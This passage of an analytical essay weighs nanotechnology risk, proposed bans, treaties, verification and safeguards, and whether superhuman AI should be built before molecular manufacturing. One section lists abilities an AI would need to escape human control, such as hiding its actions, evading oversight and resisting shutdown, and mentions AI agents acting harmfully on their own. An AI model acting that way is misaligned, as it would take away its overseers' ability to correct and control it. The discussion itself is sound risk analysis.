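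The essay's author doubts that AI could do the same, because thinking machines were the field's founding idea and are also what the companies sell. That seems a good point about business, but it has less to do with safety, since a technology can be quite unlike its advertising and still be dangerous. The essay also treats Smalley's objections as ruling out atom-by-atom building, a view that is hard to maintain after CBN's experiments on silicon.

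Ball made a second criticism in October 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story, and that critics should dispute the framing rather than the probabilities. The Associated Press reported a similar view from Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk. He called the scenarios "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit.

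If frightening stories are good for business, that may explain why this one spreads, but it can't show that the story is false. The explanation also fits nanotechnology badly, because researchers in that field tried to distance themselves from grey goo. Nor does a profit motive easily explain the case of Geoffrey Hinton, whom Ball himself mentions. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google so that he could speak more freely about the danger.

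### Predicting a win without naming the move

Coxon wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and many people who share his fears think it is a mistake to try. MIRI wrote that predicting in detail what a superhuman AI would do "seems impossible today", just as a chess player can't predict the moves of a program that will beat them.

Chess shows that this kind of forecast can be perfectly respectable. Players have ratings based on past results, and if one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, the expected share of the points is

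$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

With a lead of 800 points, the stronger player should score about 99%. Nobody has to name a single move.

The formula works because the ratings come from thousands of games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A good club player would expect to beat the program if it started without its queen and both rooks. An AI would start its contest with humanity on computers that people own, with no factories or power stations of its own, and nobody knows how large a handicap that would be. MIRI answers that the real world allows far more kinds of move than chess, which should favour the cleverer side. It probably does, but there are no past contests from which to estimate how much.

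Refusing to name a scenario has advantages. Every added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to be true, and a listener who finds a flaw in one scenario may wrongly conclude that there is no danger. If Yudkowsky had never mentioned diamondoid bacteria, critics would have spent less time on the strength of proteins and more on whether AI can be controlled.

Leaving the method unnamed makes the claim very hard to test. When a chemist shows that one route fails, a defender can always point to routes that nobody has thought of, much as Drexler could always draw another molecule for Garfinkel. Governments can't guard against an unnamed method either, except by restricting AI itself. MIRI is right that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, but it doesn't make bad outcomes more likely either. The case for expecting catastrophe therefore has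 to rest on other grounds, mainly the claim that most goals an AI might have would be bad for us.

A better approach is to name the abilities an AI would need without specifying its plan. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these is a chemistry skill, and researchers can measure them all. If AI kept improving at science and programming for years while these abilities hardly changed, the case for catastrophe would be weaker. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting on their own in harmful ways, which is some evidence for the case. Tests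 of these abilities can show whether an AI can get past a particular company's safeguards, but defeating all of humanity would be far harder.

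## What rules and restraints have been proposed for nanotechnology itself?

People who fear molecular machines have proposed restraints ranging from a ban on the research to a short set of voluntary guidelines. Governments have not adopted any of the stricter proposals, and the laws that mention nanotechnology deal mostly with toxic particles and research budgets. Much of the argument has been about enforcement, because a small team can do the early work in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

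### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the strictest of the well-known proposals in an essay for Wired (2000). The only realistic course he could see was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had genetic engineering and robotics in mind as well as nanotechnology. Joy had liked Drexler's *Engines of Creation* when he first read it, but physicists later persuaded him that assemblers might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when another physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He then thought assemblers quite likely within twenty years, and he found some of Drexler's safeguards naive.

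Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country's research on them also helps its enemies. The United States stopped without asking for anything in return, and treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The same reasoning applies quite well to a weapon that copies itself, but less well to a factory that would also make medicines and computers, because a country that gave it up would lose those too. Joy accepted that commercial and military uses are harder to separate for the new technologies than they were for nuclear technology.

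Drexler had already tried relinquishment in private. The American law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003) recounts in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that Drexler at first kept quiet about his idea for fear of where it might lead. He soon realised that other people could think of it too, and later found that Richard Feynman had published the basic principles decades earlier. He decided to try to steer the technology instead.

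In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, called on governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately (*The Big Down*, 2003). Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group also proposed shutting down all research and development on molecular manufacturing. The group wanted no such work "even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it. It proposed an international convention on new technologies to carry out the assessment. By the time of *Nanotech* (2004), it was describing a permanent body that would track new technologies and accept or reject them.

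The evidence for these two halts was very different. Shoppers were already using nanoparticles. The ETC Group (2003) pointed out that some were in sunscreens for babies, and that regulators did not test a nano-sized material if they had approved the same substance in larger grains. Kevin Ausman, of a federally funded nanotechnology centre at Rice University, credited the group with being the first outside science to address the toxicity of nanomaterials, but was dismayed that it also warned of things like "green goo", which he considered science fiction (Taipei Times, 2003). Almost nobody was researching molecular manufacturing in 2003, so a halt to that research would have stopped almost nothing.

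Critics of a ban argued that it would do harm. In a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said a worldwide shutdown would drive the research underground and could create a dangerous black market. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* emphasised the harm of delay, since ETC's own director, Pat Mooney, believed nanotechnology could end hunger and disease.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, gave the fullest version of the objection. He argued that attempts to block the research will fail and will slow responsible groups more than irresponsible ones. Defences against dangerous replicators would take a lot of work to develop, so the world might face the first attack without any. Joy himself had moved some way towards this view by late 2003, when he spoke of the need to "give the good guys a head start".

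Freitas supports his case with an example from Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds claims that this is why German missiles later hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. The law did keep British enthusiasts from testing rockets in the 1930s. But the German army paid for the missiles that hit London, and the act did not stop the British government from paying for its own. The example suggests that a country can fall behind through lack of interest at least as easily as through a ban.

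Reynolds also argues that a ban is useless unless it is universal and perfect. If it stopped 99.999% of the research but missed a few projects run by rogue states, he thinks those projects could do as much harm as before, and nobody else would have countermeasures. This assumes that a few isolated teams could develop the technology, which was easier to believe in 2003 than it is now. Even CBN, which has company and government funding, is still adding carbon two atoms at a time. A hidden group without open suppliers, new recruits or colleagues to consult would presumably be slower, so even an imperfect ban might delay the technology considerably.

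The long lack of funding for assemblers has had nearly the same effect as relinquishment, though nobody planned it. No black market appeared, presumably because there were no assemblers to sell. Nobody developed defences either, so Freitas's objection would still apply if somebody suddenly built one.

### Treaties

In 2002, in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, Howard proposed a treaty modelled on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction from space. He suggested treating "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules, as a similar sanctuary, and included a draft text. He also offered a fallback draft that would have outlawed all nanoscale research and development. The Foresight Institute objected that this would halt nearly all scientific and technological progress. That objection is largely accurate, because the ban would cover much of chemistry, biology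 and chip-making.

The comparison with outer space is not very close. In 1967 only a few countries could reach orbit, and anyone with the right radar could detect their launches, whereas every chip factory and biology department works in inner space. Howard is more convincing about timing. He wanted arms-control negotiators to take up nanotechnology early, and the Outer Space Treaty shows the advantage of doing so, because no country had to give up a bomb it had already put in orbit. Gsponer (2002), in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, supported Howard's call and added that nanotechnology might contribute to new types of nuclear weapon.

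Jürgen Altmann proposed a narrower approach, preventive arms control, which would leave most research alone and ban particular weapons before armies deploy them. He asks whether a proposed weapon would weaken existing treaties or the laws of war, make war more likely, or endanger people and the environment in peacetime. On those grounds he recommended bans on metal-free guns and most very small mobile robots, and a ten-year moratorium on implants that have no medical purpose. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people is a good precedent, because governments agreed to it before such weapons were in general use.

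Bans of this kind apply only to weapons somebody has already thought of, but the owner of a nanofactory could design a new one in an afternoon. Altmann's approach can partly address this by banning whole classes of weapons. For instance, a ban on armed robots below a certain size applies to any design. Class bans would still miss a completely new kind of weapon.

Some nanotechnology weapons would already be illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs, other biological agents and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that harm people through their action on life processes. Both apply based on an agent's intended purpose, regardless of whether it is made in a flask, a fermenter or a nanofactory. A tiny machine built to release a poison would therefore violate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

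A machine that injured people mechanically is a harder case, because it is not obviously biological and does not work by chemistry. For a free-living replicator, lawyers would have to decide whether something that was never alive can be a "biological agent". They have also looked to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use in war of poison gas and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The word "devices" might cover molecular machines, although the diplomats of 1925 were thinking about gas. Even if it does, the Protocol forbids only their use, so a country could still build them.

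Article 36 (2017), a British disarmament group, warns that the existing treaties could fail to cover some new weapons, because nanomaterials blur the distinction between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. A military nanofactory would most likely make ordinary drones and missiles, which are clearly outside both conventions no matter how quickly it makes them.

### Telling a forbidden laboratory from a permitted one

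Joy wrote that verification becomes more difficult as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, and chemical inspectors for unusual ingredients. According to Reynolds, nanotechnology researchers in 2003 mainly used computers and scanning probe microscopes, which were fairly cheap and which laboratories often built themselves. He expected more distinctive equipment to appear as the field matured, but thought it would then be too late for a ban.

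Some invented numbers show why this matters so much. Let $g$ be the fraction of laboratories doing forbidden work, $s$ the chance that inspectors recognise one of them, and $f$ the chance that they wrongly suspect an innocent one. The fraction of suspected laboratories that are really guilty is

$$\frac{s\,g}{s\,g + f\,(1-g)}.$$

Suppose that 10,000 laboratories own suitable instruments, that ten are breaking the rules, and that inspectors identify 90% of those ten. If the inspectors also suspect 2% of the innocent laboratories, they will have about 209 suspects, of which nine are guilty. If the forbidden work needed equipment with no other use, the share of innocent laboratories suspected might fall to 0.01%, which would leave about ten suspects, nine of them guilty.

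CBN's experiments suggest that inspectors would have a slightly better chance of finding such work. Building with carbon on silicon takes much more than a home-made microscope, and the custom tool molecules have few other uses. But many physics departments own cold, very clean vacuum chambers. A nanofactory doubling its own machinery would be far easier to find because of its electricity use, but by then there might be only days left to act.

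Countries have also resisted inspections in the past. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, notes that the United States and Russia never agreed to "anytime, anywhere" inspections even of their nuclear sites. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one. It wanted to protect companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence research. Companies would also own much of the research on molecular machines, and Joy hoped that new kinds of legal protection for their secrets would make inspections acceptable.

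He also wanted scientists to take something like a doctor's oath and to report violations, even if they would suffer greatly for it. Such reports may be more useful than inspecting equipment, since the people in a laboratory usually know what the work is for. Reporting would work best in countries where an informer can safely talk to a journalist. For this reason, Hughes argues that effective control requires open, democratic societies, and that the main danger comes from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed states.

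### Safeguards built into the machines

Designers could also make the machines themselves safer. In the spring of 1999 the Foresight Institute brought together people from science, defence, environmental work and law to draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. Reynolds lists the principles in the version of 2000, which include these:

- artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment;
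- self-copying manufacturing systems should not evolve, and the instructions they copy should contain no errors;
- designs should limit how far a replicating system can spread and make it traceable;
- developers should study the environmental consequences and try to keep to the effects they intend;
- companies that certify that they follow the guidelines could get cheaper insurance;
- where possible, only responsible people who have agreed to the guidelines should get the means to develop the technology.

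One way to meet the first requirement is to make replicators depend on the artificial ingredient that Bostrom mentioned. Designers could also encrypt a replicator's instructions, so that any random change would produce nonsense instead of a slightly different machine, or limit how many generations it could produce.

A limit on generations is much more useful for tiny machines than for big ones. Twenty doublings would turn one of the replicators in Drexler's bottle into about a million, weighing roughly a fifty-millionth of a gram in total, but would turn a one-kilogram nanofactory into a thousand tonnes of nanofactories.

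The guidelines are voluntary, and someone who wants a dangerous machine can ignore them. Reynolds says that safeguards of this kind would probably prevent accidents, but would only help against deliberate abuse without preventing it, and he considers abuse the real problem. So the guidelines work best against accidents, which Drexler and Phoenix had largely stopped worrying about by 2004.

Their supporters point to genetic engineering. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned experiments with tumour viruses and a gut bacterium, but postponed them when colleagues worried that the work might create an infectious cancer. Leading scientists called for a moratorium on the riskiest experiments in 1974, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the rules binding on research it funded, and many companies followed them voluntarily.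 The feared epidemics never came, and a large industry developed. Reynolds calls this the most successful example of technology control of the century, and thinks professional habits can influence behaviour in places police cannot reach.

Asilomar is a good model for preventing accidents when the people involved want to prevent them. But the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding funding, and no funding agency has similar power over research on assemblers. The rules also did not keep genetic engineering out of weapons. Hughes describes how the Soviet Union, before it collapsed, applied the techniques to smallpox and other diseases.

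### Banning the worst machines, and locking the rest

Freitas wanted the law to restrict nanotechnology according to its danger, as it does with explosives and aircraft. Almost anyone can buy a highway flare or fly a kite, but only specialists may handle plastic explosives and only governments buy jet fighters. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves. It would have exempted ordinary biology, which NIH rules already covered, and computer simulations. Phoenix and Drexler agreed in 2004 that nobody should be allowed to build anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

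A ban on free-living replicators is the easiest of the prohibitions to defend, because nanofactories don't need them and a ban would sacrifice almost nothing. It would also give police and governments clear grounds to act against anyone found trying to build one. Freitas admitted that criminals and outlaw governments break bans, so he also wanted monitoring. He proposed using satellites to detect unexplained warm patches on the Earth's surface, since growing replicators give off heat, and a long-term research programme to develop ways to stop them. Satellites might well detect grey goo, but they couldn't distinguish a weapons factory from any other warm building.

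*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares accidents with molecular machines to fires. A kitchen extinguisher can put out a burning pan, sprinklers protect a hotel, and fleets of aircraft fight a forest fire. The book predicts an equally effective set of responses to molecular machine accidents. But people learned to fight fires over thousands of years, from fires that destroyed many houses and several cities. With replicators, they would need most of the equipment, and some idea of how to use it, before the first serious outbreak.

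Locked factories are meant to deal with misuse of the ordinary machines. In Treder and Phoenix's 2003 plan, as Hughes describes it, each nanofactory would run encrypted software that blocked tampering and the manufacture of dangerous products. Only vetted engineers could see the code. The biologist George Church has proposed similar controls for machines that make DNA. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories, fit them with electronic locators, register them with an international authority and program them not to make dangerous germs.

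Such locks would stop casual misuse, but they would have to be extraordinarily good to stop everyone. If each of a million factories had a one-in-a-million chance of being unlocked in a given year, and these chances were independent, the chance that somebody unlocked at least one would be

$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 63\%.$$

In practice the chances would not be independent, because factories of the same design would share flaws. One unlocked factory would also be enough if it could make others. The maker could reduce this risk by selling machines that physically cannot build a factory, whatever software they run, and guarding the few that can. That would sacrifice some of the speed and low cost that made nanofactories attractive, and give whoever guarded those machines a great deal of power.

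### Active shields

Drexler expected that some dangerous replicators would get loose or that somebody would release them on purpose. In *Engines of Creation* he proposed "active shields", automated defences spread through the environment that would find and destroy these replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy thought the shields would be as dangerous as the replicators. He wrote in *Wired* that nothing could prevent a shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the living world it was supposed to protect.

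By Freitas's figures, his patrol of the world's plant and animal cells would need around 10²¹ machines, which would fit into about 1,000 cubic metres (less than half an Olympic swimming pool) and use ten gigawatts of power. Random errors would hardly matter, because living things lose cells all the time. The serious danger is an error that all the machines share. If they ran the same program and it misidentified a common protein as an intruder, they would attack that protein everywhere at once.

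Even a shield that worked perfectly could be used as a weapon. Whoever controlled the patrol would have machines inside the citizens, soldiers and crops of every rival country, and could give those machines new instructions. No government would willingly accept that from an enemy, and many would be uneasy accepting it from a friend. A country that saw a rival building such a shield might attack before the shield was ready, a risk Mark Gubrud also described for shelters and interceptors.

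Freitas wanted the defensive machines to be unable to copy themselves if possible. Factories would make them in advance and store them until someone found an outbreak. The defensive machines then couldn't multiply out of control, and keeping them in a warehouse is much less threatening than having them patrol inside people's bodies. Stored machines can't detect an outbreak, though, so this plan depends on satellites and other instruments finding it early. The plan is reasonable if grey goo is as easy to see as Freitas calculated, but it offers little protection from a weapon designed to stay hidden.

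### Soldiers, civilians or a world agency

Reynolds compared three policies: prohibition, military control, and light regulation of civilian research. Besides the problem of hidden laboratories, he objected that a ban would have to define nanotechnology, a term that researchers seeking grants had stretched to cover even advanced chip-making. If the law banned only assemblers, people could legally do nearly all the preparatory work and finish it in secret. A broader ban would subject much of electronics and biotechnology to a slow permit system.

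Military control might appeal to governments because earlier inventions, such as steam navigation and repeating firearms, had given Western countries almost unchallenged power over the rest of the world. The American model for such control is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some ideas are secret from the moment anybody has them. Reynolds retells the story of a small company that tried to patent an invention and learned that its staff could not legally keep working on it without security clearances. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme asked the authorities for a safe for his calculations about nuclear weapons. They were alarmed because he had no clearance and had broken the law by doing the calculations.

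Reynolds also expects a secret programme to be less safe, since fewer people would be looking for its mistakes. If nanotechnology led to cures for cancer and old age, the officials in charge could offer them to their political supporters. Such a programme could also give one country the sudden lead that worried Phoenix.

He instead prefers light regulation, with plenty of open civilian research. Laboratories would have to contain their replicators, and only licensed professionals could work with the riskiest machines. Export controls would slow the spread to hostile countries, and he would rely on professional ethics for much of the remaining protection. He warns that very strict rules are often self-defeating, and cites the US workplace safety agency, which set such demanding rules for toxic substances that by 1990 it had controlled only ten.

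Reynolds's own argument against a ban also counts against licensing, because inspectors who cannot find a hidden laboratory defying a ban cannot find one working without a licence either. He answers that open research would at least give everyone else the knowledge to respond. This is a good answer if defence is possible at a reasonable cost, but if attackers have a lasting advantage, open research would mostly help them.

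Hughes, an American sociologist, agrees with Joy about the danger and with Reynolds that a ban would not work, but he thinks light national regulation is far too weak. He wants international agencies that can inspect laboratories, backed by penalties from economic sanctions to military force. Automated systems would monitor the world for dangerous technology, and officials would review some kinds of research before publication. Because there is no ordinary market for preventing a hypothetical disaster, governments would fund research on defences, partly by taxing companies that profit from the technology.

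Hughes acknowledges obstacles to his own plan. The United Nations could not force Sudan to admit investigators during the killing in Darfur, and both companies and governments resist inspection. He concedes that the agencies he proposes may sound as unrealistic as voluntary relinquishment. He responds that hardly anyone foresaw the end of the Soviet Union, and that waiting for a catastrophe to create the political will would be a poor plan because humanity might not survive it. Some people say that so much regulation amounts to a ban. Hughes replies that most twentieth-century inventions came from large laboratories that were already regulated.

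He is probably right that only worldwide rules could control a technology that anyone can copy, but that doesn't make governments more likely to accept them. Some parts of his plan are much easier than others, since countries could share satellite data, register sensitive equipment and pay for research on defences without first setting up an agency that can go to war.

### The laws that exist

The main American law on nanotechnology is the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003. It authorised almost $3.7 billion for research over four years, and Congress continued to fund the National Nanotechnology Initiative through annual budgets after that. The act does not prohibit anything, but The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reports that Congress required some of the money to go to research on social, ethical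 and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The act also ordered a study of whether self-replicating machines, and their release into the environment, needed standards or guidelines.

Other rules treat nanotechnology as a source of possibly toxic materials. In 2007 at least four American agencies shared responsibility for regulating these materials, under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate a Samsung washing machine as a pesticide, because the company advertised that silver ions from the machine killed bacteria. Samsung could have avoided the rule by changing only the advertisement. In late 2006 the city of Berkeley, California, passed an ordinance requiring companies that used or studied nanomaterials to disclose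 what they were doing.

Regulators later filled some of the gaps that the ETC Group had complained about. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency began requiring manufacturers to report on certain nanoscale chemicals. In 2020 the European Union began requiring companies to give specific safety data on the nano-sized forms of substances they register. Such rules cannot control molecular machines, because the quantities involved are too small. CBN's largest published pattern contains eighteen carbon atoms, while the American rule exempted small amounts made for research and European registration starts at one tonne a year.

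Some lawyers think special rules for nanotechnology are a mistake. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, argue that a product made with nanotechnology is not necessarily riskier than the same product made without it. They describe "Magic Nano", a German bathroom cleaner that went on sale in 2006. Within days, dozens of people complained of breathing problems, several went to hospital, and activists called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Public concern quickly faded after the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, although this made no difference to how ill the victims were.

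Marchant and colleagues conclude that the law should not single out a process unless there is evidence that it is riskier than the alternatives. This is sensible for a bathroom spray, since all the harm comes from what is in the can. With a nanofactory, the process is the main reason for concern, because a machine that makes harmless plates could be making more nanofactories later the same day. Marchant and colleagues also suggest that any special rules should expire or be reviewed at fixed intervals, because the technology changes faster than legislatures do.

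## Does nanotechnology give a reason to hold back AI, or to build it sooner?

Bans, treaties and locks act on nanotechnology directly. Another approach is to influence what else exists by the time it arrives, especially whether people already have a superhuman AI to help them. Fear of molecular machines has led to opposite policies on building such an AI. Around 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build one as fast as possible, so that it would arrive before the machines did. Two decades later, he was using the machines to explain why nobody should build one.

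### The race to build AI first

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a route to the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," because he thought weapons made with nanotechnology would destroy the world if nobody changed course.

To work out how fast research would have to go, he guessed when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. On those dates, AI would come ten years too late. He therefore set 2010 as the target for AI and said 2005 would be better. Uploading was so far behind that he saw no hope of speeding it up enough.

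He said much less about how the disaster would happen. He found Gubrud's paper on arms races convincing, but admitted that he could not picture the stages nanotechnology would go through or how governments would react. If nanotechnology did come first, he wanted people to have designs ready for space stations where part of humanity could survive. He also wanted a design for a crude AI that would use speed to compensate for its lack of insight, once nanotechnology had provided the computers.

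On the Extropians list in March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, so he said he could not be picky about what kind of superhuman intelligence came first. Another list member, den Otter, replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) that Yudkowsky was overrating nanotechnology, which would be fairly simple technology in the hands of fairly simple people, and underrating superhuman minds. He compared the two dangers to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". His own plan involved escaping to Mars, and he wanted to delay any superhuman mind until he could become one himself. Yudkowsky later came to hold a view close to den Otter's comparison of the two dangers.

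The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, opened in July 2000, aiming to build the AI. That October, the introduction on its website gave the institute's best guess that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". A later essay, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes the introduction.

The institute published its fullest statement of the case the next year, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which used "friendly AI" to mean an AI that acts in ways people would recognise as benevolent. Yudkowsky argued that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because it can have a conscience, so a friendly AI employed in nanotechnology would work eagerly on defences and refuse to design weapons. He concluded that AI was the better problem to tackle first, because success with AI would make nanotechnology much safer, while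 success with nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer.

He also thought that fear of one risk could push people into a bigger one. Suppose one policy carries a 20% chance of extinction. Another offers a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of facing a danger that is 90% likely to kill everyone. The second policy leads to extinction about 86% of the time, but it sounds more hopeful because it might avoid the risk altogether. He considered giving up AI research an example of this mistake, because he did not believe that giving it up could work. He preferred what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and helping to develop it.

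Given his dates, this was a reasonable plan. If a technology likely to kill everyone is ten years away, a risky attempt to get protection in time may be worth making. But the case for the plan depended almost entirely on those dates. He had moved the nanotechnology date earlier after reading about a few laboratory breakthroughs and some large investments, and no nanofactory had appeared by 2010.

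### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, describes the race as a mistake. He grew up believing that people who worried about new technology were nearly always wrong. In 1997 or 1998 he noticed other enthusiasts making foolish claims about how easy it would be to defend against nanotechnology. Some talked of impregnable diamond walls, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of that argument, he realised for the first time that humanity might not survive.

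He had been planning to build AI anyway. When he saw the danger, he kept the plan and gave it a new justification. He now thinks he should have stopped and reconsidered everything. This admission is unusually frank, and it is a reason to be suspicious of the original argument, since he was already enthusiastic about AI when he concluded that building it was the best protection.

The next steps had little to do with nanotechnology. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says he first worked full-time on how to give an AI a morality in 2000. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls having to say "I don't know how to do this yet." Readers discussing the essay place this moment in late 2002, when he concluded that building a friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. An encyclopedia entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, says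 that the organisation began by trying to speed AI up and has concentrated on its risks since 2005.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied to that 2008 essay that making an AI safe would take longer than making the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the plan leads to a good result. Yudkowsky, whose main argument in 1999 had been that time was running out, now advised ignoring rivals and "the ticking clock" long enough to see what the problem required.

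By March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In an article for *Time* that month, he said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. One danger he mentioned was that an AI initially confined to the internet could develop molecular manufacturing.

His opinion of what the machines could do had hardly changed. In 1999 he expected people to build them and fight a war using them, so AI seemed like a way to save people. Later he expected an AI to build them, and by then he also thought nobody knew how to make such an AI care about people.

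He had also changed his mind about whether a halt could work. In 2001 he thought that ever faster computers would bring AI within reach of uncooperative governments, then of small factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He said that people who wanted to give up AI should first get rid of all nuclear weapons, as a test. But training the strongest AI systems has required huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. That makes a halt easier to enforce than he expected, though better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

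Yudkowsky's forecasting record is a fair reason to be cautious about both positions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his forecasts, argues that nobody in the early 2000s had good enough grounds to be very confident that AI would improve suddenly. He was wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, and he was as confident then as he is now. Still, he publicly explained why he changed his conclusion, which few forecasters do.

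### Which should come first?

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom turned the idea of a race into a general principle. He doubted that a ban could stop any technology with large commercial uses, but thought people might still affect the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. For biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

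He recommended getting superintelligence early. It would bring dangers of its own, but people would have to face those sooner or later anyway. A superintelligence could also advise on policy, and it would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an effective defence by greatly speeding up nanotechnology. But he thought nanotechnology should perhaps come first if the safest way to a superhuman mind is to upload a human one, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

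He returned to the question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the argument there is easy to write down. Let $a$ be the chance that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe. Let $n$ be the chance that nanotechnology causes one if people face it alone, and $m$ the chance if they have a safe AI to help them. Humanity's chance of surviving both is

$$\text{nanotechnology first: } (1-n)(1-a), \qquad \text{AI first: } (1-a)(1-m).$$

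Both expressions contain the factor $1-a$, so building AI first gives a better chance of survival whenever $m$ is smaller than $n$, however dangerous AI may be. With $a$ at 20%, $n$ at 10% and $m$ at 1%, the chance of survival is 72% if nanotechnology comes first and about 79% if AI does. If $a$ is 90% instead, the chances are 9% and 9.9%.

Bostrom himself noted that the comparison assumes AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people need time to learn how to control AI, hurrying makes it more dangerous. Nanotechnology may also never arrive, so delaying AI doesn't necessarily mean that nanotechnology will come first.

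Let $r$ be the danger from a rushed AI, and $q$ the chance that nanotechnology arrives during the wait for a safer one. Rushing is the better policy only if

$$(1-r)(1-m) > (1-a)\bigl[1-qn-(1-q)m\bigr].$$

The table shows how much extra danger from AI would be worth accepting under different assumptions. In every row, AI is 20% likely to cause a catastrophe if people take their time, and nanotechnology is 1% likely to cause one if they have a safe AI. All the numbers are illustrative.

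| View of nanotechnology | Chance it arrives during the wait | Chance of catastrophe without AI's help | Rushing is worthwhile if AI danger stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and very deadly | 90% | 75% | 74% |
| Certain to come, less deadly | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| Unlikely to come soon, very deadly | 5% | 75% | 23% |
| Unlikely to come soon, less deadly | 5% | 10% | 20.4% |

The top row is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1999. Someone who holds that view should accept an AI that is more likely than not to kill everyone. On the bottom row's assumptions, building AI sooner is a mistake if it adds even half a percentage point to the danger from AI. The same formula leads to opposite conclusions mostly because the two rows use different estimates of how soon nanotechnology will arrive.

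Also, $m$ is small only if the first superhuman AI is safe and the people in charge use it for protection, which is a large assumption. If several hostile governments had obedient AIs, each might order its AI to design weapons, and nanotechnology could then be more dangerous than without AI.

A better argument for wanting AI first is that nanotechnology would probably make AI more dangerous. Molecular machines could build much more powerful computers. In 2001 Yudkowsky pointed out that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one friendly, so careless groups could build one when previously only careful groups could. In the formula, $a$ would be higher if nanotechnology had come first. This is a reason not to speed up nanotechnology, but it doesn't follow that anyone should speed up AI.

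Lara Foster, a reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, objected that the first nanotechnology accident would more likely poison a water supply and kill several thousand people than kill everyone, and that strict regulation would follow. Another reader, Zubon, replied that machines able to copy themselves every six minutes would multiply too fast for anyone but an AI to react. Zubon did not account for the limits on food and heat that make such growth outdoors so unlikely. If smaller accidents came first as warnings, $n$ would be lower and there would be less reason to build AI sooner.

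Differential development is also difficult in practice, because the same research often helps both attack and defence. The tools that CBN uses to place carbon on silicon could one day help make either a weapon or a defence. Bostrom regarded work as neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country did it and gained a lead, but every country considers itself responsible. The principle works best for technologies useful only for protection, such as instruments that detect replicators.

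### Could a safe AI stop everyone else?

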